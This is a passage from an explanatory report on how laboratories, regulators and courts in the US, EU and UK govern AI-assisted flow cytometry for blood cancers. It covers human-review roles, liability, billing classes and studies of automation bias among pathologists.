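Medicare adds a financial reason for physician review because it pays separately for running a flow panel and for a physician's interpretation of the results. A physician must interpret the results to bill for an interpretation, so a laboratory cannot bill an unreviewed AI report as one. Pathologists therefore have income at stake when they argue that only pathologists should interpret these tests.

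The College of American Pathologists (CAP) is a private body, but a CAP-accredited laboratory that ignores CAP's checklists puts its CLIA standing at risk, because CMS accepts CAP's inspection in place of its own. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Revisited* (2026), a blog post that consists largely of ChatGPT output, collects CAP's statements on AI. It reports that CAP told the federal health department in February 2026 that CAP's checklists require the director to validate or verify AI algorithms before patient testing. The checklist items it lists concern digital pathology, meaning images of slides, so a flow cytometry laboratory would need to check the current checklists for the requirements in its own discipline.

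In 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license US physicians, issued guidance stating that physicians are responsible for how they use AI and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected its advice. A medical board could use this guidance when deciding whether a physician acted properly, although it is not a statute.

### What FDA clearance adds

CLIA regulates laboratories, while the FDA regulates the products they buy. A manufacturer must state each product's intended use, which covers what it is for, which samples it is used on, and who uses it. In 2017 the FDA authorized Beckman Coulter's ClearLLab reagents, a set of antibody panels for leukemia and lymphoma, and created a device category for products of this kind. Under the regulation, these products are an aid to diagnosis, and a "pathologist or equivalent professional" should interpret the results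 together with other clinical and laboratory findings.

This is the closest FDA wording comes to requiring an expert reader for this test, but the requirement is weak. "Should" is weaker than "must", and "equivalent professional" could include someone who is not a pathologist. The sentence also describes a category of product and does not specify how many people must open the file or whether the interpreter may rely on gates drawn by software.

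If the FDA clears an AI tool for use with a pathologist's review, the clearance provides no evidence that the tool is safe without that review. Epstein Becker Green explains that a laboratory that modifies a cleared test must establish the test's performance itself, as it would for a test the FDA had never reviewed. Adding AI gating to a cleared antibody panel, or removing a review that the instructions call for, would normally count as a modification.

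Expert review does not exempt commercial software from FDA regulation either. In 2016 Congress exempted some programs that support clinical decisions, if the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. But the exemption excludes software that analyzes a signal from a diagnostic instrument, which is what a gating network does.

### Tests that laboratories build themselves

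The Mayo network and ARUP's triage flag reached patients without FDA clearance because each laboratory built its tool for its own use. Regulators call such a test a laboratory-developed test (LDT). For decades the FDA maintained that LDTs were medical devices but mostly chose not to enforce its rules on them. In May 2024 it issued a regulation to phase out that policy. A laboratory trade association and a professional society, the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), sued. A federal court in Texas struck the regulation down on March 31, 2025.

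Judge Sean Jordan reasoned that an LDT is a professional service that trained people perform, whereas a device is a physical product that a manufacturer sells. He also held that Congress had chosen to oversee such services through CLIA. The FDA did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the earlier wording of its rules.

A US laboratory can therefore introduce its own AI tool as part of an LDT once its director has established the test's performance under CLIA. The ruling does not protect a company that sells AI software to laboratories. It also did not address AI, so the status of an in-house network becomes less certain if the laboratory gives or licenses it to another institution. New York, which runs its own laboratory program, can require state approval of an LDT even when the FDA does not require FDA approval.

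The ruling makes the director's role more important. For a commercial product, FDA reviewers examine the manufacturer's evidence before any patient is tested, and the laboratory then checks the product locally. For an in-house network, the laboratory's director may be the only person with legal authority to stop it before launch, and may also have helped build it.

### The dispute over what counts as laboratory work

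On July 16, 2026, CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked the public whether the CLIA regulations need updating. Their questions included how laboratories use AI to interpret results, how they verify its performance, and whether the rules for high-complexity tests should cover AI and cloud analysis. They also asked about "data-only" facilities, which process or interpret laboratory data but never handle a sample. Epstein Becker Green describes a general consensus, based on CMS guidance, that CLIA does not regulate such facilities.

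This matters for flow cytometry because the data are easy to separate from the sample. Suppose a hospital runs a patient's blood through its cytometer and uploads the file to a company, whose server labels the events and sends the file back. The hospital holds a CLIA certificate, but the company controls the model and decides when to update it. Innolitics' *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories* (2026) argues that a contract naming the hospital as "the laboratory" would not settle the company's role. Innolitics, a consultancy that advises software makers on FDA rules, recommends establishing who validates each component, who controls updates, who releases the final result and who handles corrections. The hospital needs to know this whatever CMS decides, because its laboratory director is responsible for the report.

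The request did not change any rules. Comments closed on September 14, and Epstein Becker Green considers formal rulemaking possible, if not likely, within one to three years. CMS will not have the federal advisory committee on CLIA to consult, because the health department dissolved it in 2025.

CAP replied on September 10. In *CLIA's future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026), it maintains that pathologists, not AI-enabled devices, interpret diagnostic tests, and that AI cannot provide a medical diagnosis or be responsible for decisions about patients. This position is sound on responsibility, but the diagnostic results described in the previous section already make it doubtful as an account of what AI can do.

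CAP also asked CMS to keep the regulations technology-neutral and to rely on the existing laboratory specialties. That would leave the director to decide whether anyone reviews a flow cytometry result, as happens now. CAP calls pathologist oversight of laboratory AI essential, but a pathologist can oversee a system by validating and monitoring it without opening every file. The summary of CAP's recommendations does not include a federal rule requiring case-by-case review. CAP also said in its reply that laboratories cannot adequately validate or monitor an AI system if the vendor withholds essential information as proprietary. A director could refuse to buy such a system now.

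In its reply, AMP (2026) similarly argued that every laboratory performing clinical testing should meet or exceed CLIA's standards. AMP's members run and interpret these tests, so AMP, like CAP, is defending its members' work as well as a view about safety.

A separate CMS proposal, also from July 2026, on how Medicare pays hospitals for outpatient care in 2027 caused more alarm. Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service* describes a plan to pay for software analyses of laboratory tests under the hospital outpatient system instead of the laboratory fee schedule. According to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), the plan would affect ten existing billing codes.

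The controversial part was CMS's reasoning. In a passage that AMP quotes from the proposal, CMS called these analyses "secondary" and wrote that they don't require a CLIA-regulated laboratory. As Discoveries in Health Policy reconstructs the argument, CLIA defines a laboratory as a facility that examines human material, so a company that receives only the data may not be one. CMS also compared the software to programs that analyze CT scans, which don't require a laboratory certificate. According to CAP, CMS wanted to treat standalone analyses like other diagnostic software.

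AMP disagreed and asked for such analyses to remain under CLIA because they contribute directly to patient care. The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM) asked CMS to withdraw the provision and first explain who would ensure that facilities outside CLIA validate their data, control quality and monitor performance. ADLM's objection is the strongest because it would hold even if CMS were right about the definition. CLIA's requirements for a responsible director and for correcting wrong reports would not automatically apply to an unregulated company that receives the data.

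CMS's reasoning fits some analyses better than others. If a program combines a laboratory's finished, issued results into a risk score, it is reasonable to call that calculation secondary. An AI that gates a flow file works at an earlier stage. Until the cell populations are identified, the laboratory has measurements but no result to report. Gating is therefore part of producing the test result, and a laboratory would be unwise to treat it as exempt just because it happens on another company's server.

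According to Discoveries in Health Policy, earlier CMS guidance from May 2023 also kept the primary laboratory's director responsible when digital laboratory data were reviewed remotely, and treated that review as testing under the laboratory's certificate. On that reading, a hematopathologist who reviews flow cytometry files at home is working under the hospital's certificate.

CMS released the final outpatient payment rule on November 4, 2026, and National Law Review's *2027 OPPS Final Rule* (2026) reports that most of its provisions take effect on January 1, 2027. A laboratory that bills for a software analysis needs to check how the final rule treats the relevant code. A payment category does not by itself release a certified laboratory from its CLIA duties for the results it reports.

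Taking the court ruling and CMS's proposal together, a company that analyzes files with software it never sells might also argue that it needs no FDA clearance because it provides a service, and no CLIA certificate because it handles no samples. That argument could fail, because the Texas court relied on CLIA's oversight when it excluded LDTs from FDA control. Still, a hospital that sends files to such a company should not assume that any regulator has examined the company's software.

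### The European Union

The EU's *In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation* (IVDR), which has applied since May 2022, covers diagnostic software as well as reagents and instruments. Software intended to diagnose or stage cancer falls into class C, the second-highest of four risk classes. Its manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that checks whether a product meets the regulation. Some older class C products may stay on the market without this certificate until the end of 2028 if their manufacturers met earlier deadlines.

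Hospitals may make and use their own diagnostic tools without review by a notified body, but they must meet more conditions than in the United States. The hospital must have a suitable quality system, meet the laboratory standard ISO 15189 or national equivalents, document the tool and publish a declaration about it. It may not transfer the tool to another legal entity. From the end of 2030 it must also justify why no equivalent commercial product meets its patients' needs. This could become difficult for in-house gating networks if companies start selling good ones.

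The IVDR does not name the profession that must interpret a leukemia test. The EU's AI Act deals more directly with human oversight, and its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when one's own judgment is better. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

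These provisions rule out a reviewer who has no power to change the AI's labels or no training in how the AI fails. They do not require a person to review each result. Article 14 requires a second human check only for certain uses of biometric identification. A laboratory could therefore argue that sampling and continuous monitoring are effective oversight of a low-risk triage flag, though this would be much harder to argue for an AI that issues diagnoses.

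Under the AI Act, AI regulated by the IVDR counts as high-risk if the product needs a notified body. Most commercial tools for blood cancer will need one, but a hospital's in-house tool generally will not. The Act originally set August 2, 2027, as the start date for the duties on these high-risk products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving that date to August 2, 2028, and a month later proposed regulating AI in diagnostics mainly through the IVDR instead. A laboratory can find the current date in the consolidated text of the Act, but under either date Article 14 does not yet bind these products.

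EU data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision when a lender relies heavily on it. It is unclear how far courts would extend that reasoning to diagnosis, but the ruling suggests that a physician's signature may not be enough if the physician almost always accepts the AI's answer without examining it.

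### The United Kingdom

Northern Ireland follows the IVDR, while Great Britain still regulates diagnostics under rules derived from an earlier EU directive. Neither the AI Act nor an equivalent British statute requires human oversight of laboratory AI in Great Britain. UK data protection law, as amended in 2025, treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement" and adds safeguards for significant decisions of that kind.

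Professional guidance does more to determine who signs a British report. The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they make when using AI. For blood cancers, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has recommended since 2016 that specialist diagnostic services combine all of a patient's results in one integrated report. NICE makes each service's director responsible for the diagnostic pathway and reporting standards. The guideline is not law, but a hospital that abandoned integrated reporting would have to explain why to the bodies that fund and inspect it.

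### Liability for following or overriding the AI

A patient harmed by a wrong report can sue the physician, the laboratory or, in some cases, the software's developer. To prove negligence, the patient must show that the defendant's care fell below the accepted standard and that this caused the harm. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) explain in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that US courts would compare the physician's decision with the standard of care, whatever the AI recommended. Having followed the AI's recommendation is therefore a poor defense for a decision that a competent hematopathologist would not have made.

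How well a physician can defend a missed finding depends on what the file showed. A physician who signed out the Mayo mantle cell case as the network had labeled it would struggle to defend the report, because the population was too large to overlook. Missing a cluster of 22 events among a million would be easier to defend, because competent experts might disagree about whether the cluster was real.

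English courts have dealt with a similar problem in cervical screening. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), women developed cancer after screeners had reported their smears as negative. The court found against the health authority after considering what was visible on the slides, whether a reasonably careful screener could have missed it, and whether a competent screener who saw it could have called the smear negative. A court could put the same questions to experts about a saved flow file, although those experts would know the outcome, which might make the abnormal cells easier to see.

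A physician who never opened the file may have no good answer to the second question. If the laboratory's approved procedure did not require opening it, the patient's lawyers would probably turn to the director and the institution, and ask whether the evidence justified that procedure.

Overriding a wrong AI result causes no legal difficulty if the correction is right. If the reviewer replaces one error with another, for example by changing a false CLL result to normal when the patient has mantle cell lymphoma, the court would again ask whether a competent expert could have reached that conclusion. Overriding a correct AI result is the more uncomfortable case.

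In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) gave more than 1,300 US adults a hypothetical lawsuit over a missed finding to test how jurors might react. About 50% of participants sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed a brain bleed, compared with about 73% when only the radiologist had missed it. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the effect.

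The participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate as a jury would, and radiology differs from flow cytometry. Still, the result suggests that legal risk could make reviewers feel safer accepting a doubtful positive than dismissing it, even though most of the useful corrections at Mayo were dismissals of false positives. A laboratory can reduce that pressure by measuring its AI's false alarm rate and keeping the reviewer's reason for an override. In a lawsuit, a reviewer could then show that disagreeing with the AI was a normal and usually correct part of the job.

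There is little case law on AI-assisted diagnosis. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, searched more than 800 US tort cases and found 51 involving physical injury linked to software. Many of these concerned ordinary software, and some had nothing to do with health care. Many disputes also settle before a court publishes a decision. Predictions about liability therefore rest mainly on general negligence law and analogies with older technology.

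The laboratory or hospital will often be the main defendant. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence, and in the UK's National Health Service a state-backed scheme normally pays claims against hospital staff. An institution can also be negligent itself if it buys an unsuitable tool, ignores warnings or gives reviewers too little time. It may be able to recover some of the cost from the developer of software it bought, unless the contract prevents this, but if it built the software itself, there is usually no outside developer to share the cost.

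Suing developers will become easier in the EU under a revised *Product Liability Directive*, which explicitly treats software as a product. Member states must bring it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it, and the developer must then rebut the presumption. The directive also counts someone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, so a hospital with an in-house network should take legal advice on whether it could be sued as one.

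## Writing down what the AI may do and what the expert must do

CLIA requires the laboratory director to specify in writing who reviews a result before the laboratory reports it. Writing only that the AI works with a "human in the loop" leaves most of that decision open. The phrase could describe a technologist who corrects gates, a physician who reads every plot, or a physician who signs a finished draft, and each would catch different errors.

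### What "human-in-the-loop" can mean

In Mayo's CLL service, the human reviewer is a technologist. Seheult and colleagues call the arrangement "DNN + 2nd review". The deep neural network (DNN) counts as the first reviewer and the technologist's correction is the second review, so only one person checks each file.

*Validation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Flow Cytometry Analysis for Immunological Disorders* (Lu, Morita et al., 2024) describes a different arrangement at Oregon Health & Science University. Technologists there normally adjust the gates and save the file for a hematopathologist's final review. In the new workflow, the commercial program DeepFlow gates the file instead and produces a PDF report with cell percentages, plots and a preliminary diagnosis. The hematopathologist can then reopen and change the gates, or read only the PDF and sign. Both would count as human-in-the-loop,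 but a physician who reads only the PDF may be the first person to look at the case and sees only the plots in the report.

The study covered 379 cases tested for immune disorders, not blood cancer, and one author is affiliated with DeepFlow's maker. The software took less than 5 minutes per case, compared with 10 to 20 minutes by hand. Zuromski and colleagues later reported that the Oregon laboratory had not used the system clinically because of problems connecting it to the laboratory information system, which holds orders and results. Hematopathologists worked out the cell percentages for the study's reference answers by manual analysis, which is the most thorough kind of expert review but saves no time.

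Some tools divide the work in other ways. *Issue highlights* (2024), a journal editorial, describes a program from the EuroFlow consortium for MRD in B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukemia. The program compares each cluster of cells with a database of normal cells and labels any cluster without a clear match "check". An expert then decides whether each "check" cluster is normal or abnormal. In a test on 174 files, the program put the abnormal cells of every patient with MRD into a "check" cluster. Manual and assisted analysis still disagreed on 30 files, so much of the disagreement probably came from how people judged those clusters.

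MAGIC-DR, a tool for AML MRD, calculates each cell's probability of being leukemic and adds it to the original file. A person then draws the gates in ordinary software, with the probability shown as a color.

The mantle cell case at Mayo, in which the network labeled about 400,000 cancer cells as normal B cells, shows why these differences matter. A technologist who looks at every B-cell population or a physician who reads every plot would see those cells. A physician who signs a draft would see them only if the report included the right plot. An expert who examines only "check" populations would see them only if the program had set that cluster aside.

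Even the phrase "every plot" needs to be defined. According to CAP Today, Mayo's newer pipeline, CCADDAS, reduces a file of a million events to about 250,000 so that the plots are easier to read. Someone who reads every plot in the reduced file relies on the software to keep the cells that matter.

### Questions a role statement must answer

A role statement is a short document that sets out what the AI does and what each person must do with its output. It has to answer six questions to be usable.

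- Which person reviews the output? The statement should name a job and the training it requires. "The user" is too vague when technologists and physicians both open the file.
- Which cases do they review, and which samples may the AI process at all? When ARUP left clotted, diluted and other poor samples out of its validation set, the AML tool's sensitivity rose from 77% to 81%.
- What do they look at? Checking only the events that the AI marked as cancer is quick, but it cannot find cancer cells that the AI labeled normal.
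- What may they change? A laboratory might let a technologist correct labels but not add a diagnosis.
- When must they escalate, and to whom? "If in doubt" doesn't help someone who is confidently wrong. Better triggers are things that anyone can see in the file, such as an event count or a missing marker.
- Who can switch the AI off, and how does the laboratory handle cases while it is off?

CAP advises laboratories to decide, when they define the clinical problem, how much human interaction they need. This is sensible because the decision can rule out some products. A laboratory that wants technologists to correct gates cannot use a tool that shows only a diagnosis.

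A rule for when to switch off the AI is easy to forget because laboratories already have rules for taking a faulty cytometer out of service, but those may not be enough. In early May 2024, lasers failed on two of ARUP's older cytometers, and the AML tool became less accurate as the signal from CD45, a marker on white blood cells, weakened. The signal was falling even in samples that met the manufacturer's specifications, so a laboratory that relied only on those specifications could have kept using the AI too long.

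Mayo displays its network's error rates on a live dashboard, but when Seheult and colleagues published their results, they had not set a threshold at which staff must act. Until a laboratory sets one, somebody needs the authority to stop the AI on their own judgment.

Stopping it doesn't have to be disruptive. Mayo's manual and AI-assisted CLL workflows ran in the same program, so technologists could return to gating by hand. At about 1,500 cases a year, or six per working day, manual gating would add less than 40 minutes of work a day.

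### The American Medical Association's classes

A laboratory also needs to judge how much control a tool should have. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains CPT, the codes US physicians use to bill for their services. CPT's *Appendix S* (AMA, 2025) sorts medical software into three classes. Assistive software detects relevant data, augmentative software analyzes or measures them, and autonomous software draws its own conclusions. Under the 2025 appendix, a physician or other qualified professional must interpret and report the output unless the software is autonomous.

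The panel that oversees CPT revised the definitions in May 2026. According to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, companies applying for billing codes were unsure where assistive software ended and augmentative software began, and physicians wanted to know when they had to interpret the output themselves. The revision takes effect in January 2027, according to AMA's *CPT® Editorial Panel Summary of Panel Actions* (2026). The new definitions, published in AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, are based on the software's output and that output's role in care.

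- Assistive software provides clinically relevant data without deriving a score, index or classification. A physician or other qualified professional must interpret the output and report on it.
- Augmentative software derives a number or category that differs in kind from the input and goes beyond adding, averaging or measuring. It does not interpret the result independently.
- Autonomous software derives such values and interprets them without a physician's involvement at the time.

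Autonomous software has three levels. At Level I, it recommends a definitive diagnosis or a specific action, which a physician must accept or reject. At Level II, the physician has a chance to stop an action before it happens. At Level III, the software itself starts an action, which continues unless a physician intervenes.

Even when software is classed as autonomous, a physician approves every recommendation at Level I. The new definition of augmentative software drops the blanket requirement for a physician's interpretation and report, so a laboratory cannot assume that a physician has reviewed the output of software labeled "augmentative". The AMA now expects existing billing codes to cover most of the physician's work.

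The distinction between assistive and augmentative is still hard to apply. ARUP's AML tool relies on a score, which suggests it is augmentative, but the AMA lists "suggestive of" among the terms assistive output may use, and a flag could easily use those words. These classes were written for billing codes, so a laboratory should use them to describe a tool, not to decide whether it is safe.

### Low-risk and high-risk uses

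Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for using artificial intelligence in clinical flow cytometry*, consider how much harm a use of AI could cause. According to the summary of their advice in *Issue highlights*, the more a tool affects clinical work, the more rigorously a laboratory should validate it. Ordering additional antibody panels and picking out cases for urgent review are low-risk uses, while interpreting or signing out cases with no human involved is high-risk. Ng and colleagues also insist that an experienced hematopathologist should always review the case, which would rule out that high-risk use.

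Much of what laboratories want from AI falls between these examples, including gates that a technologist corrects and classifications that a physician confirms. Das and Das help with these cases by distinguishing a low-risk tool that prioritizes slides for expert review from a system that influences leukemia classification, MRD interpretation or treatment. By that standard, Mayo's network is not low-risk, even though a technologist corrects its labels.

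The table applies both approaches to four common tasks. AMA's appendix does not classify these tasks, so the second column is an interpretation of its definitions.

| Task | AMA class | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gating that a technologist corrects | Augmentative, because the AI assigns each event to a class | Moderate to high for MRD, because the gated count becomes the result |
| Changing the order of the queue | Augmentative if it relies on a score | Low if unflagged cases still get their usual review |
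| Ordering an extra antibody panel | Augmentative or autonomous Level I if a person places the order; Level II if the order proceeds unless someone cancels it; Level III if the software places it | Low, since the usual cost of an error is an unneeded panel |
| Classifying the whole case | Augmentative if the output is a score; autonomous Level I if it is a definitive diagnosis | High without a reviewer, and moderate to high with one |

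The two approaches can rank the same tool very differently. Software that orders panels by itself might fall in AMA's most autonomous class, yet a mistake would mostly waste reagents and staff time. Gating sounds more limited, but an error can change an MRD result and the patient's treatment. AMA's classes help determine who must act after the AI produces its output, and the risk classes show how carefully the laboratory must test the tool and check its work.

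A low-risk use can become riskier without any change to the software. ARUP's tool missed 96 AML cases in routine use, including one with 40% blasts. If technologists started to treat the absence of a flag as reassurance, such misses could delay diagnoses. The role statement should therefore require them to review unflagged cases as they did before the tool was introduced.

### Ordering an extra panel

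At ARUP, reviewing the screening tubes and running the follow-up panels for suspected AML takes 27 hours on average, partly because cases wait for a technologist.

*Potential for Process Improvement of Clinical Flow Cytometry*, supported by the University of Washington's laboratory medicine department, describes software that predicts when to order a second panel to distinguish CLL from mantle cell lymphoma. Simonson, Lee and Wu used 9,635 cases from 2016 to 2018, including only the first from each patient; the laboratory had ordered the second panel in 887 of them (9%). They trained the classifier on 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest, where it was right 94% of the time and had an area under the curve of 0.95.

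The system then ran in real time on 376 consecutive cases over about two and a half months in 2020, sending an automatic email whenever it predicted that a case needed the second panel. The area under the curve fell to 0.89, though accuracy was still 94%. The positive predictive value was 51% and the sensitivity was 78%. There were 17 false positives, and the other counts in this table are reconstructed from the published rates.

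| | Laboratory ordered the panel | Laboratory did not order it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sent an alert | 18 | 17 | 35 |
| AI sent no alert | 5 | 336 | 341 |
| Total | 23 | 353 | 376 |

A program that never sent an alert would also have been 94% accurate, but the alerts were informative. About half of the cases with an alert got the second panel, compared with 6% of all cases.

In 14 of the 17 false positives, the patient already had a diagnosis that was not included in the classifier's input. A patient with known CLL can still have CLL cells in the blood, so the file may look like one that needs the second panel. But the laboratory already knows what the cells are and usually has no reason to order it. The classifier may have identified the cells correctly but lacked the patient's history. Using only each patient's first case may have made these errors more likely, because the training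 data would have contained few follow-up samples.

Without those 14 alerts, 18 of the remaining 21 (86%) would have been correct. If the software had access to the record, it would be safer to show the earlier diagnosis next to the alert and let a technologist decide than to suppress alerts for patients with a known diagnosis. Suppression would also hide a patient with CLL who develops a second lymphoma or whose original diagnosis was wrong.

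The study measured whether the classifier agreed with the laboratory's decisions, so a "false positive" means only that the laboratory did not order the panel. The classifier could have been right in the three cases without a prior diagnosis. The study was also observational. According to Zuromski and colleagues, the predictions did not affect clinical work because the project lacked a laboratory information system and an interface that could alert technologists. The study therefore cannot show whether alerts would speed up diagnosis or lead staff to order unnecessary panels.

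On these numbers, it is still better to leave the order to a person. At the study's rate, software that placed orders itself would run about 80 unneeded panels a year, whereas a technologist would have about 14 alerts a month to check. The role statement could say that the software proposes a panel and the technologist checks the patient's earlier diagnoses before ordering it. It could also say that staff continue to order panels for cases without an alert, because the classifier missed about five of the 23 cases that needed one.

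Technologists should also look for other explanations before dismissing an alert. Nine of the AML flags that ARUP's pathologist reviewed were genuine false positives, but all nine cases still needed an expert's attention. Six patients had between 8% and 14% myeloid blasts, just below the laboratory's 15% trigger for extra panels. Two had large populations of abnormal plasma cells, and one had a B-cell lymphoblastic cancer.

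### The validator–integrator

Das and Das's "validator–integrator" is the most developed proposal for the hematopathologist's own role. It covers slides and genetics as well as flow cytometry. They based it on a review of the literature and have not tested it in a working laboratory. For trainees, they break the role into six steps:

1. Define what the AI tool is for.
2. Check that the sample or data are adequate.
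3. Interpret the AI's output and any indication of its confidence.
4. Compare the output with an independent human assessment and with other tests.
5. Resolve any disagreement.
6. Document the final interpretation, including the AI's role and limitations.

In MRD testing, the validator–integrator also decides whether rare events meet the reporting threshold. If the AI's output has low confidence or conflicts with other findings, Das and Das want a manual review, a repeat analysis or a discussion among specialists. They also want a qualified pathologist to review and sign off on every AI-generated result.

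This is specific enough to teach from. A trainee could compare automated gates with manual ones, decide whether a flagged population is cancer or regenerating marrow, and record why they accepted or rejected the AI's answer. Das and Das would judge competence by watching trainees do such tasks, which is a better test than asking whether they can operate the software.

The proposal requires a pathologist to sign off every result, but it is not specific enough to run a service. It does not define "low-confidence" or "discordant" for any particular test, or name anyone who can switch the AI off. It also assigns gate checking to a pathologist or hematologist, although technologists do this at Mayo. A laboratory that adopted the wording unchanged would either misdescribe its workflow or move about 105 hours of work a year from technologists to physicians.

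A fully independent assessment in step 4 would also take a lot of time, because someone would have to gate the file by hand without seeing the AI's labels. Doing this for every case would cancel the time saving, which Seheult and colleagues estimate at 158 hours a year for Mayo's CLL test. It makes more sense for training, validation and a sample of routine cases, and the laboratory should specify when it requires this.

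The proposal is easier to use if the laboratory treats validation and integration as separate jobs. In a CLL MRD service, a technologist can validate the labels and a hematopathologist can integrate the result with everything else known about the patient. Other lymphomas could be missed, however, if the hematopathologist assumes that the technologist has looked for them while the technologist thinks that only the CLL count matters. The laboratory must therefore assign that search to someone in the role statement.

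### A role statement for CLL MRD

The example below is for a service like Mayo's, which analyzes about a million events per file. It requires the technologist to look for other lymphomas, including by checking B cells that the network labeled normal, because most of the positive cases that Mayo's network missed were not typical CLL.

The technologist refers files in the equivocal range of 10 to 19 abnormal events and files that trigger a drift alert. Mayo had 26 drift alerts in six months, about one a week, so referring them all would take little time. Seventeen came from patients with heavy CLL and nine from patients with other B-cell disorders or unusual immunophenotypes, so referring them could also catch serious errors.

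The hematopathologist looks at the B-cell plots in every case, which is more than CLIA requires. A laboratory with too few hematopathologists could limit this review to referred cases, but it would depend on technologists to recognize every unusual population. Anyone who uses the network may stop it, since stopping it adds a few minutes per case, but only the director may restart it, because a faulty network could affect every patient.

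> The network labels events in CLL MRD files but does not issue results. A trained technologist opens every file, checks all B-cell populations, including those labeled normal, and may change any label. The technologist refers the case to the hematopathologist if the file has 10 to 19 abnormal events, a B-cell population that does not fit CLL, a drift alert, or a label that the technologist cannot settle. The hematopathologist reviews the corrected B-cell plots in every case and the whole file in referred cases, compares the result with the patient's history and other tests, and may change labels, order tests or reject the result. Only the hematopathologist signs the report. Either of them may stop using the network and gate by hand, but must tell the laboratory director the same day. Only the director may restart the network.

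## Designing the review so that errors are caught

A role statement can require a technologist to check every B-cell population, but whether the technologist finds an error depends on what the screen shows, when the AI's answer appears, and how much time the technologist has to look.

False positives are easier for a reviewer to find than false negatives. If the network marks 30 normal events as CLL, the reviewer checks those events because they caused the positive result. But 30 CLL cells labeled as normal are mixed in with a million other events. Seheult and colleagues point out that these cells could be in any of the normal classes, so the reviewer has no obvious place to start.

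Reviewers may also search less carefully when the AI marks nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and its test set contained unusually many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

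A summary figure will not solve the problem either, because a small number of cancer cells barely changes it. Suppose a patient has 10,000 normal B cells, 6,000 with kappa and 4,000 with lambda, a ratio of 1.50. Adding 100 CLL cells, all with kappa, raises the ratio to 1.53, which still looks normal. The reviewer can see those 100 cells only on a plot that uses another marker to separate them from the other B cells. A laboratory should therefore choose a fixed set of plots that the reviewer opens in every case, whatever the AI has marked. For a CLL test, the set should include B cells that lack CD5, because Mayo's network missed several such cancers.

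### How wrong advice affects experts

No published experiment has measured automation bias in flow cytometry. The closest evidence comes from pathologists looking at tissue. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. The participants first worked alone, then saw the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was a real model, accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

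With the AI's help, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But some estimates crossed the 25% threshold, the minimum that a common method of DNA sequencing needs, and these changes introduced more mistakes than they corrected. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert crossed that threshold to agree with the AI, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

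Rosbach and colleagues report a 7% rate of automation bias, which is those 38 cases as a share of all assisted estimates. The denominator includes images on which the AI was right and images on which the expert had been wrong from the start. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong.

The rate could also be too high because everyone worked alone first and with the AI second, and nobody repeated the task without AI. A person who estimates 23% one day may well say 27% two weeks later, so some of the 38 reversals could be ordinary inconsistency.

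The experts' shift toward the AI's estimate is harder to explain that way. After adjusting for the expert's own first answer, the final estimate was about 4.4 points higher for every 10 points higher the AI's estimate was. This effect, called anchoring, was weaker but still present when the AI's estimate was poor. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

Harmful reversals were equally common with and without time pressure, at 19 each, but their mean error was larger with the countdown (27.8 points) than without it (19.4). *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report of the same experiment, also reports how far people moved toward the AI's answer in these cases, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). The average was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65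 with it. With only 19 cases in each group, these differences are suggestive at best.

The effects are much larger when readers have first come to trust an AI. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and no patient's care depended on the ratings, so these figures are not estimates of what happens in a clinic.

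These results apply best to tasks in which a hematopathologist estimates a quantity by eye, such as the percentage of blasts on a marrow smear. They apply less well to gating, because a technologist at Mayo can inspect each marked event and has minutes rather than ten seconds. Mayo's technologists also reversed the network's call in about one case in five, so they were clearly not accepting whatever it produced. But nearly all those reversals corrected false positives, so they are little evidence of how hard the technologists looked for cancer the network had missed. A laboratory should assume that the bias exists in cytometry, but should not assume that the 7% figure applies there.

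### Reading before or after the AI

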